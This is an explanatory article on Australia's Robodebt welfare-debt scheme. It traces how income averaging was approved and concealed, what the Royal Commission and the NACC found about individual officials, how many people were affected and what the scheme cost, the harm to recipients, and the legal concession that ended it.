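The Liberal–National Coalition won office in September 2013 promising to control the budget and reduce debt. In July 2014 Kevin Andrews, the minister responsible for DSS, proposed that a committee of departments plan how to recover money the public owed the government, and consider methods including data matching and online services. DHS staff were already considering similar ideas. LSJ, the journal of the Law Society of New South Wales, traces Robodebt's main features to a DHS minute of June 2014, which did not list legislation as an obstacle.

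DHS described the idea to DSS in October 2014 but intended to develop it alone. DSS consulted its own lawyers, who warned in November that averaging might conflict with the Act's fortnightly income test. DSS policy staff were firmer, advising that averaging did not comply with the legislation and might produce the wrong debt, according to the Royal Commission's overview chapter, reprinted in Tasmanian Times.

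LSJ reports that the Royal Commissioner, Catherine Holmes, found no evidence that DSS gave DHS this advice at the time. But DHS knew of it by late January 2015, when DSS sent comments on a draft of the proposal.

### How averaging dropped out of the proposal

On 12 February 2015 DHS put the idea to Marise Payne, Minister for Human Services, and Scott Morrison, Minister for Social Services and later prime minister, in an Executive Minute, a briefing that asks for a decision. Morrison had said in January that he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". DHS told the ministers that the law's fortnightly test limited its ability to replace manual reviews, and that the new approach would need legislation, according to advice from DSS. Morrison signed the minute on 20 February, agreeing that DHS should develop the proposal and work with DSS on the necessary changes to policy and law.

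Those changes would have been hard to get through Parliament. The government would have had to retrospectively rewrite the rules under which people had received payments for years. It also depended on minor parties and independents in the Senate. Kylie Kilgour, the deputy commissioner who led the National Anti-Corruption Commission investigation, found that senior officials generally understood that a proposal needing legislation was less likely to go ahead.

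Within a week of Morrison's signature, DHS had changed the proposal on paper. Malisa Golightly, a senior DHS official, told Serena Wilson of DSS that Morrison wanted to proceed without legislation. Wilson replied on 26 February that, without legislation, DHS could not change how it calculated income. The next day Mark Withnell, who ran the DHS division responsible for the scheme, told two DSS officials that a revised proposal would not involve averaging. He then had the text amended to leave out averaging and to state that the approach would not change how DHS assessed income.

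The proposal was ready for a draft budget submission by 3 March. Cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee, the group of ministers that decides what goes into the budget, approved it on 25 March.

DHS still planned to review all of the roughly 867,000 mismatches, and its estimate of gross savings had fallen only from A$1.2 billion to A$1.1 billion. It could not reach those figures without averaging the income of people who did not reply. Holmes therefore found it "not credible" that anyone closely involved believed the plan no longer used averaging.

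Some of them may still have believed the scheme was lawful. Jason Ryman and Scott Britton, who worked on the proposal under Withnell, reasoned that compliance officers had always averaged income as a last resort when they could not find better evidence. They thought a person who ignored a letter also left DHS without better evidence, so averaging that person's income would be nothing new. Both inquiries accepted that the two men sincerely held this view.

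The argument uses "last resort" in two senses. Compliance officers were meant to search for fortnightly records before using averaging, but under Robodebt DHS lacked better evidence partly because it had stopped looking. Kilgour found that none of the main DHS officials understood the Act's fortnightly rules well enough, and that they had not properly involved their department's lawyers. Yet by 25 March the DSS officials whom Withnell had misled knew that the plan still included averaging, and had come to accept the DHS argument for it.

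The Cabinet process was supposed to catch this kind of problem. Other departments examined each New Policy Proposal, the document ministers use to make a budget decision, which included a checklist covering whether the measure needed legislation. Kilgour found that ministers treated a signed proposal as the department heads' guarantee that officials had identified and explained every issue. The committee met for four to six hours at a time over six to eight weeks, and Robodebt was one of 51 proposals from the social services portfolio alone. Members mostly read the Department of Finance's summaries and paid little attention to the attached proposals.

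Kilgour reasoned that Finance must have understood that the savings came from averaging, but no department objected to how the proposal described the plan. Checking the costs did not establish whether the plan was lawful. She concluded that if officials had first obtained competent independent legal advice, Cabinet would very probably not have approved the scheme without new legislation, if at all.

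### Pilots, staff and public complaints

The 2015 pilot gave DHS an early chance to see how averaging worked. A draft briefing of 2 July 2015 for Kathryn Campbell, the department's secretary, recorded that most people in the pilot had not responded and that DHS had raised debts against them from the matched tax data. Golightly decided that the briefing should not go to Campbell. The result might not have alarmed DHS, since the pilot was meant to apply averaging to people who did not reply. A proper evaluation would have tested whether the averages were right by comparing some of those debts with payslips.

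Holmes found that DHS staff also had trouble with the online system after its launch. The department gave them few good ways to raise problems with its leaders. Holmes recommended that Services Australia genuinely consult frontline staff when designing programs, and that its managers set up a process to review and respond to staff feedback.

Witnesses told Kilgour that Golightly bullied subordinates, and that few were willing to disagree with her or bring her bad news. Withnell called her "extremely difficult to work with and more difficult to work for". Golightly died before the Royal Commission began, so she could not give her own account. Some of these witnesses had an interest in blaming her. Several credible witnesses described her as honest.

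In December 2016 the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community welfare organisations, wrote to the Minister for Human Services. It explained that averaging produced inaccurate debts and objected to penalising people when DHS had not established that it had contacted them. By then, news outlets were reporting on many people whose debts were demonstrably wrong, some of whom had first heard of the debt from a debt collector.

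Ministers and officials responded by attacking critics in the media and insisting that the system had not changed. Holmes thought the government should have abandoned the scheme or drastically revised it at the start of 2017. The New Daily (2023) reported her finding that Christian Porter, then the social services minister, misled the public about the rate of complaints and the fairness and lawfulness of the process. She also found that a later minister, Stuart Robert, quoted debt accuracy statistics that he knew could not be right. Bill Shorten, the minister who received her report, read out that passage at a press conference (Department of Social Services, *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*).

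### The Ombudsman's 2017 investigation

The Commonwealth Ombudsman opened an investigation in January 2017. Unlike the critics in the media, he could ask departments for their legal advice.

Wilson said she first heard the phrase "averaging as a last resort" on 15 January, the day before DSS met the Ombudsman's staff to discuss the scope of the inquiry. She asked for legal advice on whether the practice was allowed. On 24 January a DSS lawyer advised that DHS could use averaged income "as a last resort" when someone had not provided their own figures after being given the chance. The lawyer cited no section of the Act or court decision. Holmes found that the advice was wrong and that pressure on the lawyer had influenced it.

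On 19 February the Ombudsman's office asked DSS for any legal advice it had about averaging income. DSS now had two contradictory pieces of advice, one from 2014 and one from 2017. At 11 am on 23 February, an official circulated a draft reply that referred to both. At 4.21 pm DSS sent a reply with only the 2017 advice. Wilson had approved it eleven minutes earlier with the words "Fine to go". Nobody could remember who had removed the 2014 advice. When Kilgour's investigation showed Wilson the emails, she conceded that she had probably made the change or told someone else to make it.

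The Ombudsman's staff asked again on 24 February, this time specifically for the advice about the need for legislation. On 1 March DSS gave them the 2014 advice but claimed it no longer applied. According to DSS, DHS had changed the process in response to its concerns so that recipients could correct the tax office's figures, and the scheme therefore no longer needed legislation.

This was false, because DHS was already planning to let recipients respond when DSS raised its objections with the minister. An earlier draft of the explanation was more honest, acknowledging that it was unclear whether DSS had misunderstood the plan in 2014 or DHS had later changed it. That acknowledgement was removed after Catherine Halbert, another senior DSS official, wrote that she thought both had happened. Kilgour noted that Halbert had no personal knowledge of those events. The explanation also failed as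 a legal argument, because giving someone a chance to correct an average does not make the uncorrected average evidence of what they earned.

DSS's secretary then wrote to the Ombudsman that the system operated "in line with legislative requirements".

In an appendix to the draft report, dated 10 March 2017, the Ombudsman's lawyers described how averaging worked, set out its defects and concluded that the Act did not authorise it. They also rejected DHS's claim that the government's guide to social security law authorised averaging. The Ombudsman's office removed the appendix before publication, and Kilgour could find no explanation.

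The Ombudsman's staff had the 2014 advice and had reached the right conclusion themselves, so the deception by DSS does not fully explain why he failed to stop the scheme. Holmes found that DHS employees had a good deal of input into his report, and that he chose not to question in the report whether averaging had a legal basis. The published version instead stated that the system's business rules accurately captured the law.

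DHS resumed the scheme. For the next two years, ministers and officials cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful, including in response to a Senate committee that had criticised it. The Ombudsman's office raised the legality of averaging again in 2018. DHS replied that it used the best available evidence, and used averaging only when people had not taken the chance to provide their own evidence. It then persuaded the office to leave the issue out of a 2019 report on how DHS had carried out the 2017 recommendations.

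### The consultants' report

DHS hired the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) in 2017 to work out what had gone wrong with the scheme's operation and how to fix it. PwC had largely finished a critical report by about June. DHS paid the rest of the contract price but never took delivery of the report.

Holmes found that Campbell had told PwC not to provide the report, in order to keep the scheme's unlawfulness from the Ombudsman. Campbell denied on oath that she had made or taken part in any such decision. Kilgour thought it more likely that Golightly had made the decision, because she managed the contract and had tried more than once to influence the results. PwC gave Kilgour eight documents, and none recorded an instruction from DHS to stop, so both accounts are inferences. In both, a senior DHS official prevented the department from receiving the critical report it had paid for.

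### The tribunal decisions

A person needed confidence and some understanding of the calculation to challenge a debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal (AAT), but DHS's documents made the calculation almost impossible to work out. Some people still challenged their debts, and a number of AAT members set them aside. The members held that an average alone could not show what a person had actually earned, and so could not prove an overpayment or a debt.

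By law, the DSS secretary had to apply government policy with due regard to relevant AAT decisions. The government could appeal to the tribunal's second tier if it thought a first-tier member had made a mistake. Under an agreement between the departments, DHS had to refer a decision to DSS if it involved a significant error of law or a significant policy issue, or was likely to attract media or parliamentary attention. DHS disagreed with the members' reasoning, so it should have referred the decisions to DSS instead of ignoring them and continuing to use averaging.

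When DHS lost at the AAT, it did not appeal. It did what the tribunal ordered in each case, such as obtaining other evidence and recalculating the debt, but kept averaging other people's income. An appeal could have produced a ruling against averaging at a higher level. The AAT did not publish first-tier decisions, so a person with the same kind of debt had no easy way to learn that someone else had won.

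### Terry Carney's article and the law firm's draft

DSS took little interest in the tribunal's decisions until mid-2018, when DHS referred one in which a member had found averaging unlawful. The member had relied on an article in which Terry Carney, a law professor and former AAT member, set out several legal objections to the practice.

The decision and the article prompted the government to ask a private law firm, Clayton Utz, whether it could use averaging to determine a person's income. In a draft that arrived in August 2018, the firm's lawyers advised that the government could not determine a person's entitlement by averaging the income that employers had reported to the tax office. Officials never had the draft finalised and did not act on it. Holmes thought they should have immediately suspended averaging or at least asked the Solicitor-General for an opinion. In September 2019, the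 Solicitor-General reached much the same conclusion as Clayton Utz.

The departments' lawyers did little to make officials deal with the warnings. Neilson (2023) reports in *'Compromised' in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* that Holmes found the lawyers "compromised" and lacking a consistently professional ethos. Government lawyers work for an employer that wants a policy to continue, but they also have a duty to give independent advice. Officials could avoid deciding whether to accept outside advice by leaving it in draft.

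### The findings against individuals

According to the Robodebt Royal Commission, Holmes used a sealed chapter to name the six people she referred to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) and to recommend referrals for civil and criminal prosecution. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* notes that the public did not learn who the six were until 2026.

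In April 2024 the NACC decided not to investigate the six people referred to it. After complaints, the NACC's inspector found that its commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six. Geoffrey Nettle, a former High Court judge, reconsidered the referrals and decided in February 2025 that the NACC should investigate all of them. Kilgour's team heard evidence in private from the six and 33 other witnesses over 35 sitting days. The NACC published her report on 11 March 2026 (NACC, 2026).

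| Person | Royal Commission | National Anti-Corruption Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell, DHS | Deliberately misled the Cabinet committee | Serious corrupt conduct: misled DSS officials, but did not provably intend to mislead the committee |
| Serena Wilson, DSS | Misled the Ombudsman at a meeting, by withholding documents and through a false explanation | Serious corrupt conduct: misled or tried to mislead the Ombudsman, but not at the meeting |
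| Catherine Halbert, DSS | Misled the Ombudsman by similar means | No corrupt conduct |
| Annette Musolino, DHS chief counsel | Dishonestly withheld legal advice in 2017 and overstated the case for averaging in 2018 | No corrupt conduct |
| Kathryn Campbell, DHS secretary | Took part in misleading the Cabinet committee, halted a request for legal advice and stopped the PwC report | No corrupt conduct |
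| Scott Morrison, minister | Allowed Cabinet to be misled and gave untrue evidence | No corrupt conduct |

Withnell gave different accounts of what he had told DSS at a meeting on 27 February 2015. He told the Royal Commission that DHS had abandoned averaging. In the NACC's hearings he said that DHS would still have averaged income, but only after a full manual investigation. His lawyers later argued that there was not enough evidence to establish what he had said at the meeting.

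Kilgour rejected all three versions. The second implied that DHS had asked Cabinet to approve a plan to recover more than a billion dollars without knowing how it would work or what it would cost, which she considered "so fanciful as to be ridiculous". But she thought Withnell might have come to believe, by the time Cabinet considered the plan, that it needed no legislation, so she did not find that he meant to mislead ministers, the central allegation in the Royal Commission's referral.

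Withnell also argued that he had acted on Golightly's instructions. Kilgour thought he had probably devised the misleading statements himself after Golightly demanded a solution, and held that an order to deceive would not have excused him. Kilgour accepted that exhaustion and pressure might reduce his moral blame.

Withnell's statements misled Wilson, among others. She believed that DHS had dropped averaging until she discovered that it had not. In 2017 she could have told the Ombudsman that DSS had withdrawn its objection because of an assurance that DHS then broke. She supported the DHS position instead, and Kilgour found that she tried to mislead the Ombudsman through the explanation of 1 March. Kilgour did not accept that Wilson had misled the Ombudsman's staff at the first meeting, since it was only for planning the inquiry. Kilgour also did not find that Wilson had deliberately withheld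 the instructions to the lawyers who wrote the 2014 advice, because the staff had not asked for them by name and Wilson had probably not thought about whether they mattered.

Kilgour did not refer either official for prosecution. The NACC can force witnesses to answer questions, but prosecutors cannot use the answers against them in a criminal trial. She did not think the evidence could prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt without the key admissions from the NACC hearings.

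The two inquiries disagreed about Morrison. Holmes found that he knew DSS had advised that the plan needed legislation, and should have asked why the Cabinet proposal stated the opposite. Kilgour did not accept that he should have noticed a problem. She reasoned that departments often changed their positions while developing a proposal, and that a busy minister who was not a lawyer was entitled to rely on their final advice. She also accepted his evidence that he had never said he wanted to avoid legislation.

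Kilgour doubted that asking would have helped, because DSS would probably have replied that it now better understood how the scheme complied with the law. Holmes expected that Wilson would have told Morrison that DHS had given up averaging, an answer that would have been hard to reconcile with the unchanged savings. Nobody can know which reply Morrison would have received. But he had agreed to pursue the "necessary" legislative change only five weeks earlier, so he had a more specific reason to ask than Kilgour's general account of ministers' workloads suggests.

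In 2023, Morrison rejected Holmes's criticisms as unsubstantiated and contradicted by documents, though he expressed regret for the scheme's "unintended consequences". After the NACC cleared him, Morrison (2026) claimed in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* that the NACC's findings showed his evidence about a longstanding practice of averaging was not untrue.

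Kilgour's report supports part of Morrison's account by confirming that officers had long averaged income as a last resort after a thorough investigation. But it does not settle whether officials told him that the kind of averaging described in the February minute was already established practice, a claim Holmes had rejected. Kilgour expressly declined to decide whether anyone had told Morrison about last-resort averaging before Cabinet approved the scheme.

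The inquiries differed partly because they had different tasks. Holmes examined how public administration had failed, while Kilgour had to decide whether particular people had acted dishonestly or breached public trust. Kilgour agreed with many of Holmes's criticisms but wrote that serious maladministration is not necessarily corruption. She also had evidence that Holmes did not, although witnesses were recalling events from eight to ten years earlier. Kilgour noted that what had come out at the Royal Commission had influenced many of their accounts.

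Bernard Murphy, the judge who approved the 2021 class action settlement, thought a blunder was more likely than a conspiracy. He saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials actually knew the scheme was unlawful. Later inquiries found deliberate deception at two important moments, but Kilgour's findings do not rule out that some officials sincerely believed a bad legal argument.

In September 2024, a separate inquiry by the Australian Public Service Commission reported that current and former officials had breached the public service's code of conduct. An official can breach the code without acting corruptly, so someone the NACC cleared could still have breached it. Holmes had recommended changing the law to make clear that the Public Service Commissioner could investigate former agency heads, so that they could not avoid scrutiny by leaving.

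### Reforms to Cabinet proposals and outside checks

To address several of these failures, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that departments state in every New Policy Proposal to Cabinet whether the plan needs legislation to operate lawfully. Departments would attach any legal advice on that question and state whether the Australian Government Solicitor, the government's central legal practice, had reviewed and agreed with it. The Commission also recommended that DSS and Services Australia document the assumptions behind any savings they expect from compliance programs.

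These rules would have made it much harder to hide the 2014 advice. They are less useful when nobody has asked for advice, because a department with no advice to attach can still state that its proposal needs no legislation. Kilgour thought the most effective safeguard would be to require an independent written opinion before any such proposal goes to Cabinet, but she considered the Royal Commission's recommendations sufficient and made none of her own.

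Holmes recommended that officials have three months to either finalise draft advice or record their reasons for not doing so. For the Clayton Utz draft, that deadline would have fallen in November 2018. She also recommended that the tribunal replacing the AAT publish first-instance social security decisions with significant legal conclusions, and that Services Australia alert senior officials to important ones.

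Holmes proposed a legal duty on agency heads and staff to use their best endeavours to assist Ombudsman investigations. An agency's lawyers would oversee its responses, and the Ombudsman would keep a log of communications with the agency. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet told Kilgour in February 2026 that the government had implemented the recommendations on the Ombudsman, most of those on government lawyers, and the main changes to Cabinet proposals.

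A duty to assist would have made it riskier for DSS to withhold or misrepresent the 2014 advice, but it would not have made the Ombudsman publish his own lawyers' conclusion that averaging was unauthorised. The log could at least show what an agency told the Ombudsman's office while the office was deciding what to leave out.

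## How many people were affected, and what did it cost?

The government demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people without a proper legal basis before it stopped raising debts on averaged income alone. About 381,000 of them had paid some A$751 million by then. These figures come from *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia judgment that approved the first class action settlement. Nobody knows how much of the money people owed, because DHS raised the debts without establishing what people had earned each fortnight. The scheme also cost the government far more than it saved.

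### Counting people and debts

Published counts run from about 381,000 people to 526,000, mainly because they include different groups:

- About 381,000 people had paid money that the government later refunded. The Royal Commission puts the refunds at A$746 million. The final report of the Senate inquiry, published by the Parliament of Australia, gives almost A$752 million.
- About 433,000 people faced a demand based on averaging, whether or not they paid. Some 52,000 of them had therefore paid nothing.
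- The figure of 470,000 in the government's announcement of May 2020 is a number of debts. One person could have several.
- Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave the figure of 526,000 people when he released the Royal Commission's report, according to a transcript from the Department of Social Services.

At the same press conference, Bill Shorten referred to the 433,000 people identified in the Federal Court and "tens of thousands of others". Albanese's count was about 93,000 higher than the court's. Yet he put the alleged debts at A$1.76 billion, almost exactly the court's total, so the higher count probably doesn't reflect much additional debt.

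News reports often use the rounded figure of 400,000, which can refer to either of the two smaller groups. The news agency AAP was counting those who had paid when it reported that the scheme recovered more than A$750 million from "almost 400,000 people".

The government returned about A$750 million and gave up its claim to roughly another A$1 billion. The Royal Commission wrote that the government refunded A$746 million and wrote off debts "amounting in total to $1.751 billion", which could be read as two separate sums. But the court treated the money people had paid as part of the A$1.763 billion demanded, and Shorten spoke of A$1.7 billion that was "either written off or refunded".

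On the court's figures, DHS demanded an average of about A$4,100 per person, and the people who paid had handed over about A$2,000 each.

### How many debts came from an average

DHS first planned to review 866,857 mismatches across three years of income. One person could have a mismatch in more than one year, so this figure is not a count of people. The government added two more years of income in its 2015 mid-year budget update and another three in the next one, bringing the total to eight.

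The Royal Commission called the 40 per cent response rate in the 2015 pilots alarming, in a passage reproduced in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. If the full scheme had the same response rate, 60 per cent of reviews would end in debts that were probably inaccurate.

That estimate leaves out people who replied but accepted the tax office's annual total. The share with averaged debts under OCI was higher, at 76 per cent (99,404 people) by late January 2017.

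The 76 per cent figure implies a group of about 131,000 people. DHS had been sending 20,000 letters a week since September, so it had probably written to many more people than that, and the figure probably describes cases that had reached a result. It also covers only the first months of the online system, before DHS changed how it contacted people, so the share may have been different in 2018 or 2019.

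### Why an unlawful debt could still be the right amount

A debt was unlawful if DHS lacked the evidence to support it, even if the amount was correct. The man with a steady income in the earlier example owed the sum that averaging produced, but DHS could not have known this from his annual income.

The government refunded or cancelled the whole debt if DHS had used averaging for any part of the calculation, even if the person did owe money. Someone who supplied payslips for most of a year and had the few remaining fortnights averaged might have got everything back. The A$1.763 billion therefore measures debts without a legal basis. DHS overcharged people by less than that, but nobody knows how much less.

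DHS could have checked how accurate averaged debts were by taking a random sample, obtaining payroll records from the employers and recalculating each debt. The debts that people challenged are a poor substitute for such a sample. People who knew a debt was wrong had more reason to challenge it, and those who still had payslips had a better chance of winning. There is no corrected figure for people who paid without asking for a review.

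The Royal Commission had no doubt that some people paid money they did not owe because they were "not in a position, practically or psychologically" to show that the debt was wrong. Others owed something but could not find out how much or why. The Commission could not say how many debts were too small to cover the cost of collecting them once people had produced payslips.

Averaging was one of several sources of error. In January 2017 a long-time Centrelink worker told a journalist about five faults that were producing incorrect debts. Besides the double counting and unjustified penalties described earlier, the system counted income it should have excluded and miscalculated the benefits people had been paid. DHS's instructions to compliance officers also made errors harder to correct. According to a summary of the worker's allegations, staff were "not allowed to check the results of the automated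 system" against evidence already on file.

A media statement dismissed the claims as incorrect. The Royal Commission called that response specious because DHS had already recognised the need for a manual check. If the worker was right, even someone whose case had been settled years earlier using payslips or information from an employer could have received a false debt.

### The promised savings

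The government expected the original package to save A$1.7 billion, and it expected much more as it extended the scheme to more years of income. AAP, citing the Royal Commission's findings, reported that the scheme saved A$406 million, less than 9 per cent of the A$4.7 billion promised.

Albanese, citing the Commission's report, said the government spent an estimated A$971.391 million on the scheme and saved an estimated A$406.196 million, leaving a net cost of A$565.195 million.

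The spending figure includes the cost of running the scheme, suspending it and winding it back, along with incidental costs. The Royal Commission's report also counts the economic cost of expert help to fix the unlawful scheme's failings and of the inquiries into it, including the Commission itself.

The savings were falling short while the scheme was still running. DHS had overestimated both the number of debts and their average size. The Commission called the online system "an abject failure". The original plan had depended on using fewer staff, but the department had to bring in large numbers of people on short-term contracts or through labour-hire firms to handle enquiries.

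The New Daily (2026) put the cost much higher, at more than A$2.4 billion, after the Federal Court approved the second class action settlement, worth A$548.5 million. The total is probably the sum of that settlement, the A$112 million from the first one and the A$1.763 billion in refunded and cancelled debts, which comes to A$2.42 billion. If so, it includes as a cost money that the government had no right to demand. The Commission compared what the government spent with what it saved, and did so three years before the second settlement. The two figures measure different things and should not be added together.

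Neither figure includes the harm the scheme did to people's health, work or trust in government. The Commission acknowledged this harm but did not try to measure it.

### Harm to recipients

The Royal Commission described the scheme's effects on recipients as "varied, extensive, devastating and continuing". Even people who could prove they owed nothing went through a stressful and time-consuming process. Others suddenly had to find money to repay benefits they might have received and spent years before.

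Current income support recipients had 28 days after the debt notice to arrange repayments, and then DHS automatically began withholding part of their payments. DHS could also issue a garnishee notice ordering a bank or another third party to hand over a person's money, including savings, wages, compensation and tax refunds. The system generated the vast majority of these notices automatically. People could also face an order preventing them from leaving Australia. Witnesses told the Commission how the threat of such an order had affected their wellbeing and how they responded to the debt.

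In 2017, a debt collection agency took A$11,500 from the bank account of Felicity de Somerville, a mother, according to The New Daily's *Robodebt victims urge action on royal commission report* (2023). Phoebe Autumn told SBS News that she had no income when she received a false debt notice. A man named only as Mr Taylor, who had been living week to week on a student payment, told The Canberra Times that he spent hours on the phone to Centrelink and "no one would listen". He was afraid he would have to defend himself in court.

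Shorten told Parliament that people had borrowed money to pay their debts, and that DHS had sent debts to homeless people and victims of domestic violence. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* noted that the specialist social security legal services advising recipients saw their distress directly while the scheme was running.

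Recipients who complained publicly risked having the government discuss their cases in the press. In 2017 the government responded to bad publicity partly by singling out recipients who had spoken to the media. The Royal Commission found that Alan Tudge, then Minister for Human Services, had abused his power by using information about social security recipients to distract from the scheme's problems and discourage criticism.

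The Senate inquiry similarly reported that the program had caused many people "devastating emotional and psychological harm", weakened their financial security and made them less willing to trust or deal with government services. That reluctance could persist after the refunds, and people who avoid Centrelink may go without payments they are entitled to.

These accounts show what the scheme did to particular people. They consistently describe confusion about the debt, difficulty reaching anyone who could fix it, and fear of what would happen next. They can't show how common each kind of harm was, because people who had suffered badly had more reason to give evidence than people who paid a small debt and forgot about it, while some of the worst affected may have been unable to come forward.

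The think tank Per Capita's *Distress amplification* (2023) links the distress to the lack of human contact and argues that automated processes can increase stress, anxiety and financial hardship. The complaints to the Ombudsman partly support this. Mr R's case ended soon after an officer took details of his earnings over the phone. But Ms H had contact with staff and still received the wrong answer, so speaking to a person helped only when that person was willing and able to examine the evidence.

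Several recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme deal with these harms. Holmes wanted Services Australia to consider a person's circumstances before trying to recover a debt, and generally to stop recovery while the debt was under review or in dispute. She also wanted people to have ample opportunity to challenge a debt before it went to collectors. In 2016 Parliament had removed a six-year limit on court action to recover social security debts, and Holmes recommended restoring it. The limit would treat welfare recipients like other debtors and make it less likely that someone would have to find payslips from a job they had left long ago.

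### Deaths by suicide

Jennifer Miller and Kath Madgwick gave evidence to the Royal Commission about their sons, Rhys Cauzzo and Jarrad Madgwick, who died by suicide after receiving Robodebts. The New Daily (2023), citing the Commission's findings, reported that debt collectors had sent Cauzzo six letters, phoned him 13 times and texted him about a A$17,000 debt that was later reduced to zero. Shorten said the previous government had told the two women that their sons' deaths had nothing to do with Robodebt.

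The Commission also knew of a third death, which appeared to result from a letter sent under the scheme in 2017. RNZ (2023) reported that Holmes was "confident that these were not the only tragedies of the kind". She held the scheme responsible for harm to the families of people who took their lives "because of the despair the scheme caused them".

Tudge knew that at least two people had died and that their families had identified the scheme as a factor. AAP quoted the Commission's finding that individual deaths may have prompted internal reviews of those cases, but that neither department then substantively reviewed its inaccurate and unlawful debts.

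Services Australia could not tell the Commission how many people had died by suicide as a result of the scheme. In a passage quoted by Eureka Street, Holmes accepted that it was hard to see how anyone could reliably gather that information. Counting everyone who died after receiving a letter would not give the number, because DHS wrote to hundreds of thousands of people and some of them would have died in the following months without the scheme. Many recipients were also ill or in hardship before they heard from DHS, so a higher death rate than in the general population would not prove that the letters caused it.

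A reliable estimate would need causes of death and a comparison with similar recipients who had not received a letter. The Commission based its findings about particular deaths on other evidence, including families' testimony and records of how DHS and its debt collectors had pursued the person who died.

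## On what legal grounds did the scheme end?

In November 2019 the government conceded that an averaged annual income could not establish that a welfare recipient owed a debt. The concession came the week before the Federal Court was due to hear a challenge by Deanna Amato, so no judge ruled on averaging after a contested hearing. A class action won compensation in 2021 for people who had paid the alleged debts, and won further compensation in 2026 after the Royal Commission uncovered new documents.

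### Madeleine Masterton's case

Madeleine Masterton, a Melbourne nurse, received Youth Allowance while studying, and DHS later demanded about A$4,000 from her. She challenged the debt in the Federal Court in 2019 with help from Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service. Centrelink cancelled the debt soon after she sued, according to Independent Australia's *The rise and fall of Robodebt*. In July, government lawyers admitted that DHS had got it "wrong", Pearson and Houston (2019) reported in *Government lawyers admit 'robo-debt' error during Federal Court action*.

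Once DHS no longer claimed any money from Masterton, the court had little reason to decide whether the original calculation was lawful, and it never did so in her case. An agency should cancel a debt when it finds a mistake, but averaging continued for everyone else, just as it did when DHS lost at the tribunal.

### Deanna Amato's debt

Victoria Legal Aid filed a second case, for Amato, on 6 June 2019. The two sides agreed on the facts, which their lawyers set out in the Australian Government Solicitor's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019).

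Amato worked for a café during 2011–12, began full-time study in February 2012, and received A$2,882.20 in Austudy for April to June. In September 2017 DHS wrote to an address she had left three years earlier. She had stopped receiving payments in 2014, so she had no duty to tell Centrelink she had moved. The second letter came back marked "return to sender", but DHS kept writing to the same address.

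Compliance officers phoned Amato on 27 and 28 February 2018 and left messages. Within an hour of the second call, an officer raised the debt. Her lawyers quoted the officer's explanation in Victoria Legal Aid's *Written Submissions of the Applicant* (2019): "Because customer failed to answer both attempts, match data will be applied". The "match data" was the tax office's figure.

The café had reported paying her A$24,811 for the year. DHS divided this by 366 days and multiplied by 14 to get A$949.05 a fortnight, which it substituted for the income she had declared. This produced a debt of A$2,924.28, A$42 more than all the Austudy she had received in the period, because the calculation included a fortnight for which DHS had paid her nothing. A penalty raised the demand to A$3,215.38.

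A person handled Amato's case because it fell under the 2017 version of the scheme. The officer had to search Amato's file for anything that might explain the mismatch. Under DHS's instructions, officers could rely on the average, but they could rely on the income a recipient had declared at the time only if someone had verified it.

In September 2018 DHS took Amato's whole tax refund of A$1,709.87. She learned this from her accountant the following January. When she phoned DHS, an officer removed the fortnight in which she had not been paid but kept the averaged income for the rest, which reduced the demand to A$2,754.82. She had been entitled to Austudy for that fortnight, but the officer did not offset the underpayment against the debt.

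After she sued, DHS used its statutory powers on 9 July 2019 to request records from the café and her bank, and both replied within two weeks. The records showed that DHS had overpaid her by A$1.48 and underpaid her by A$486.64. DHS waived the A$1.48 and, on 28 August, repaid the tax refund and the A$60 she had paid in instalments.

Amato's case nevertheless continued, and The New Daily's *Centrelink clears robo-debt in legal case* (2019) reported in September that the court still expected to hold a hearing. She was claiming A$92 in interest for the time the government had held her money. Her lawyers argued that, to decide that claim, the court first had to decide whether the debt, the penalty and the seizure of her refund were lawful.

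### The Solicitor-General's opinion and the concession

The Solicitor-General gave his opinion in September 2019, while the government was preparing to defend Amato's case. He reached a conclusion similar to that of Clayton Utz's 2018 draft, again because of the fortnightly income test.

Amato's lawyers filed their written arguments on 11 November. On 19 November the government announced that it would stop raising debts solely on averaged income. According to Victoria Legal Aid, the government confirmed that it made the change after receiving legal advice about the court challenges then under way. On 25 November it wrote to the court conceding that the debt, the penalty and the seizure of the refund were unlawful. The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court* noted that the hearing was a week away.

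### Three legal defects

**No evidence of a debt.** Under sections 1222A and 1223 of the *Social Security Act 1991*, a person owes a payment back as a debt only if they were not entitled to it. Amato's lawyers argued that, before demanding repayment, an official must have a rational basis for deciding that the person was not entitled to the payment.

The Act does not expressly require such a decision, so they relied on a 1982 case, *Director-General of Social Services v Hangan*. The government had argued there that a debt arose automatically, without a decision that a tribunal could review. The court held instead that an official had to determine that the money was recoverable before trying to recover it. On that reading, the government needed evidence of a debt before it could demand payment.

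DHS's only information about Amato's earnings was an annual total, which could not show what she earned between April and June, and her own fortnightly declarations, which it instructed officers to disregard. Her lawyers called a decision made on that basis irrational. They also pointed out that Parliament had given DHS powers to obtain fortnightly records, and had allowed it to spread income over longer periods in certain circumstances, none of which applied to Amato. Those provisions would have had little purpose if officials could average income whenever they liked.

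As a fallback, Amato's lawyers argued that even if a debt could arise without an official's decision, she owed nothing because she had been entitled to her payments. That argument would have failed for anyone Centrelink had overpaid. The argument about evidence applied to recipients whether or not Centrelink had overpaid them, so it was more important for people other than Amato.

DHS had to establish that a debt existed, but the scheme reversed this burden of proof by making recipients prove that they had been entitled to money they had received years before. Officials usually defended averaging as a last resort for people who had not taken the chance to explain, but Amato was never given that chance.

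Victoria Legal Aid's list of what the government conceded does not include the burden of proof as a separate item. This makes little practical difference, because if an average is not evidence of a debt, the recipient has nothing to disprove.

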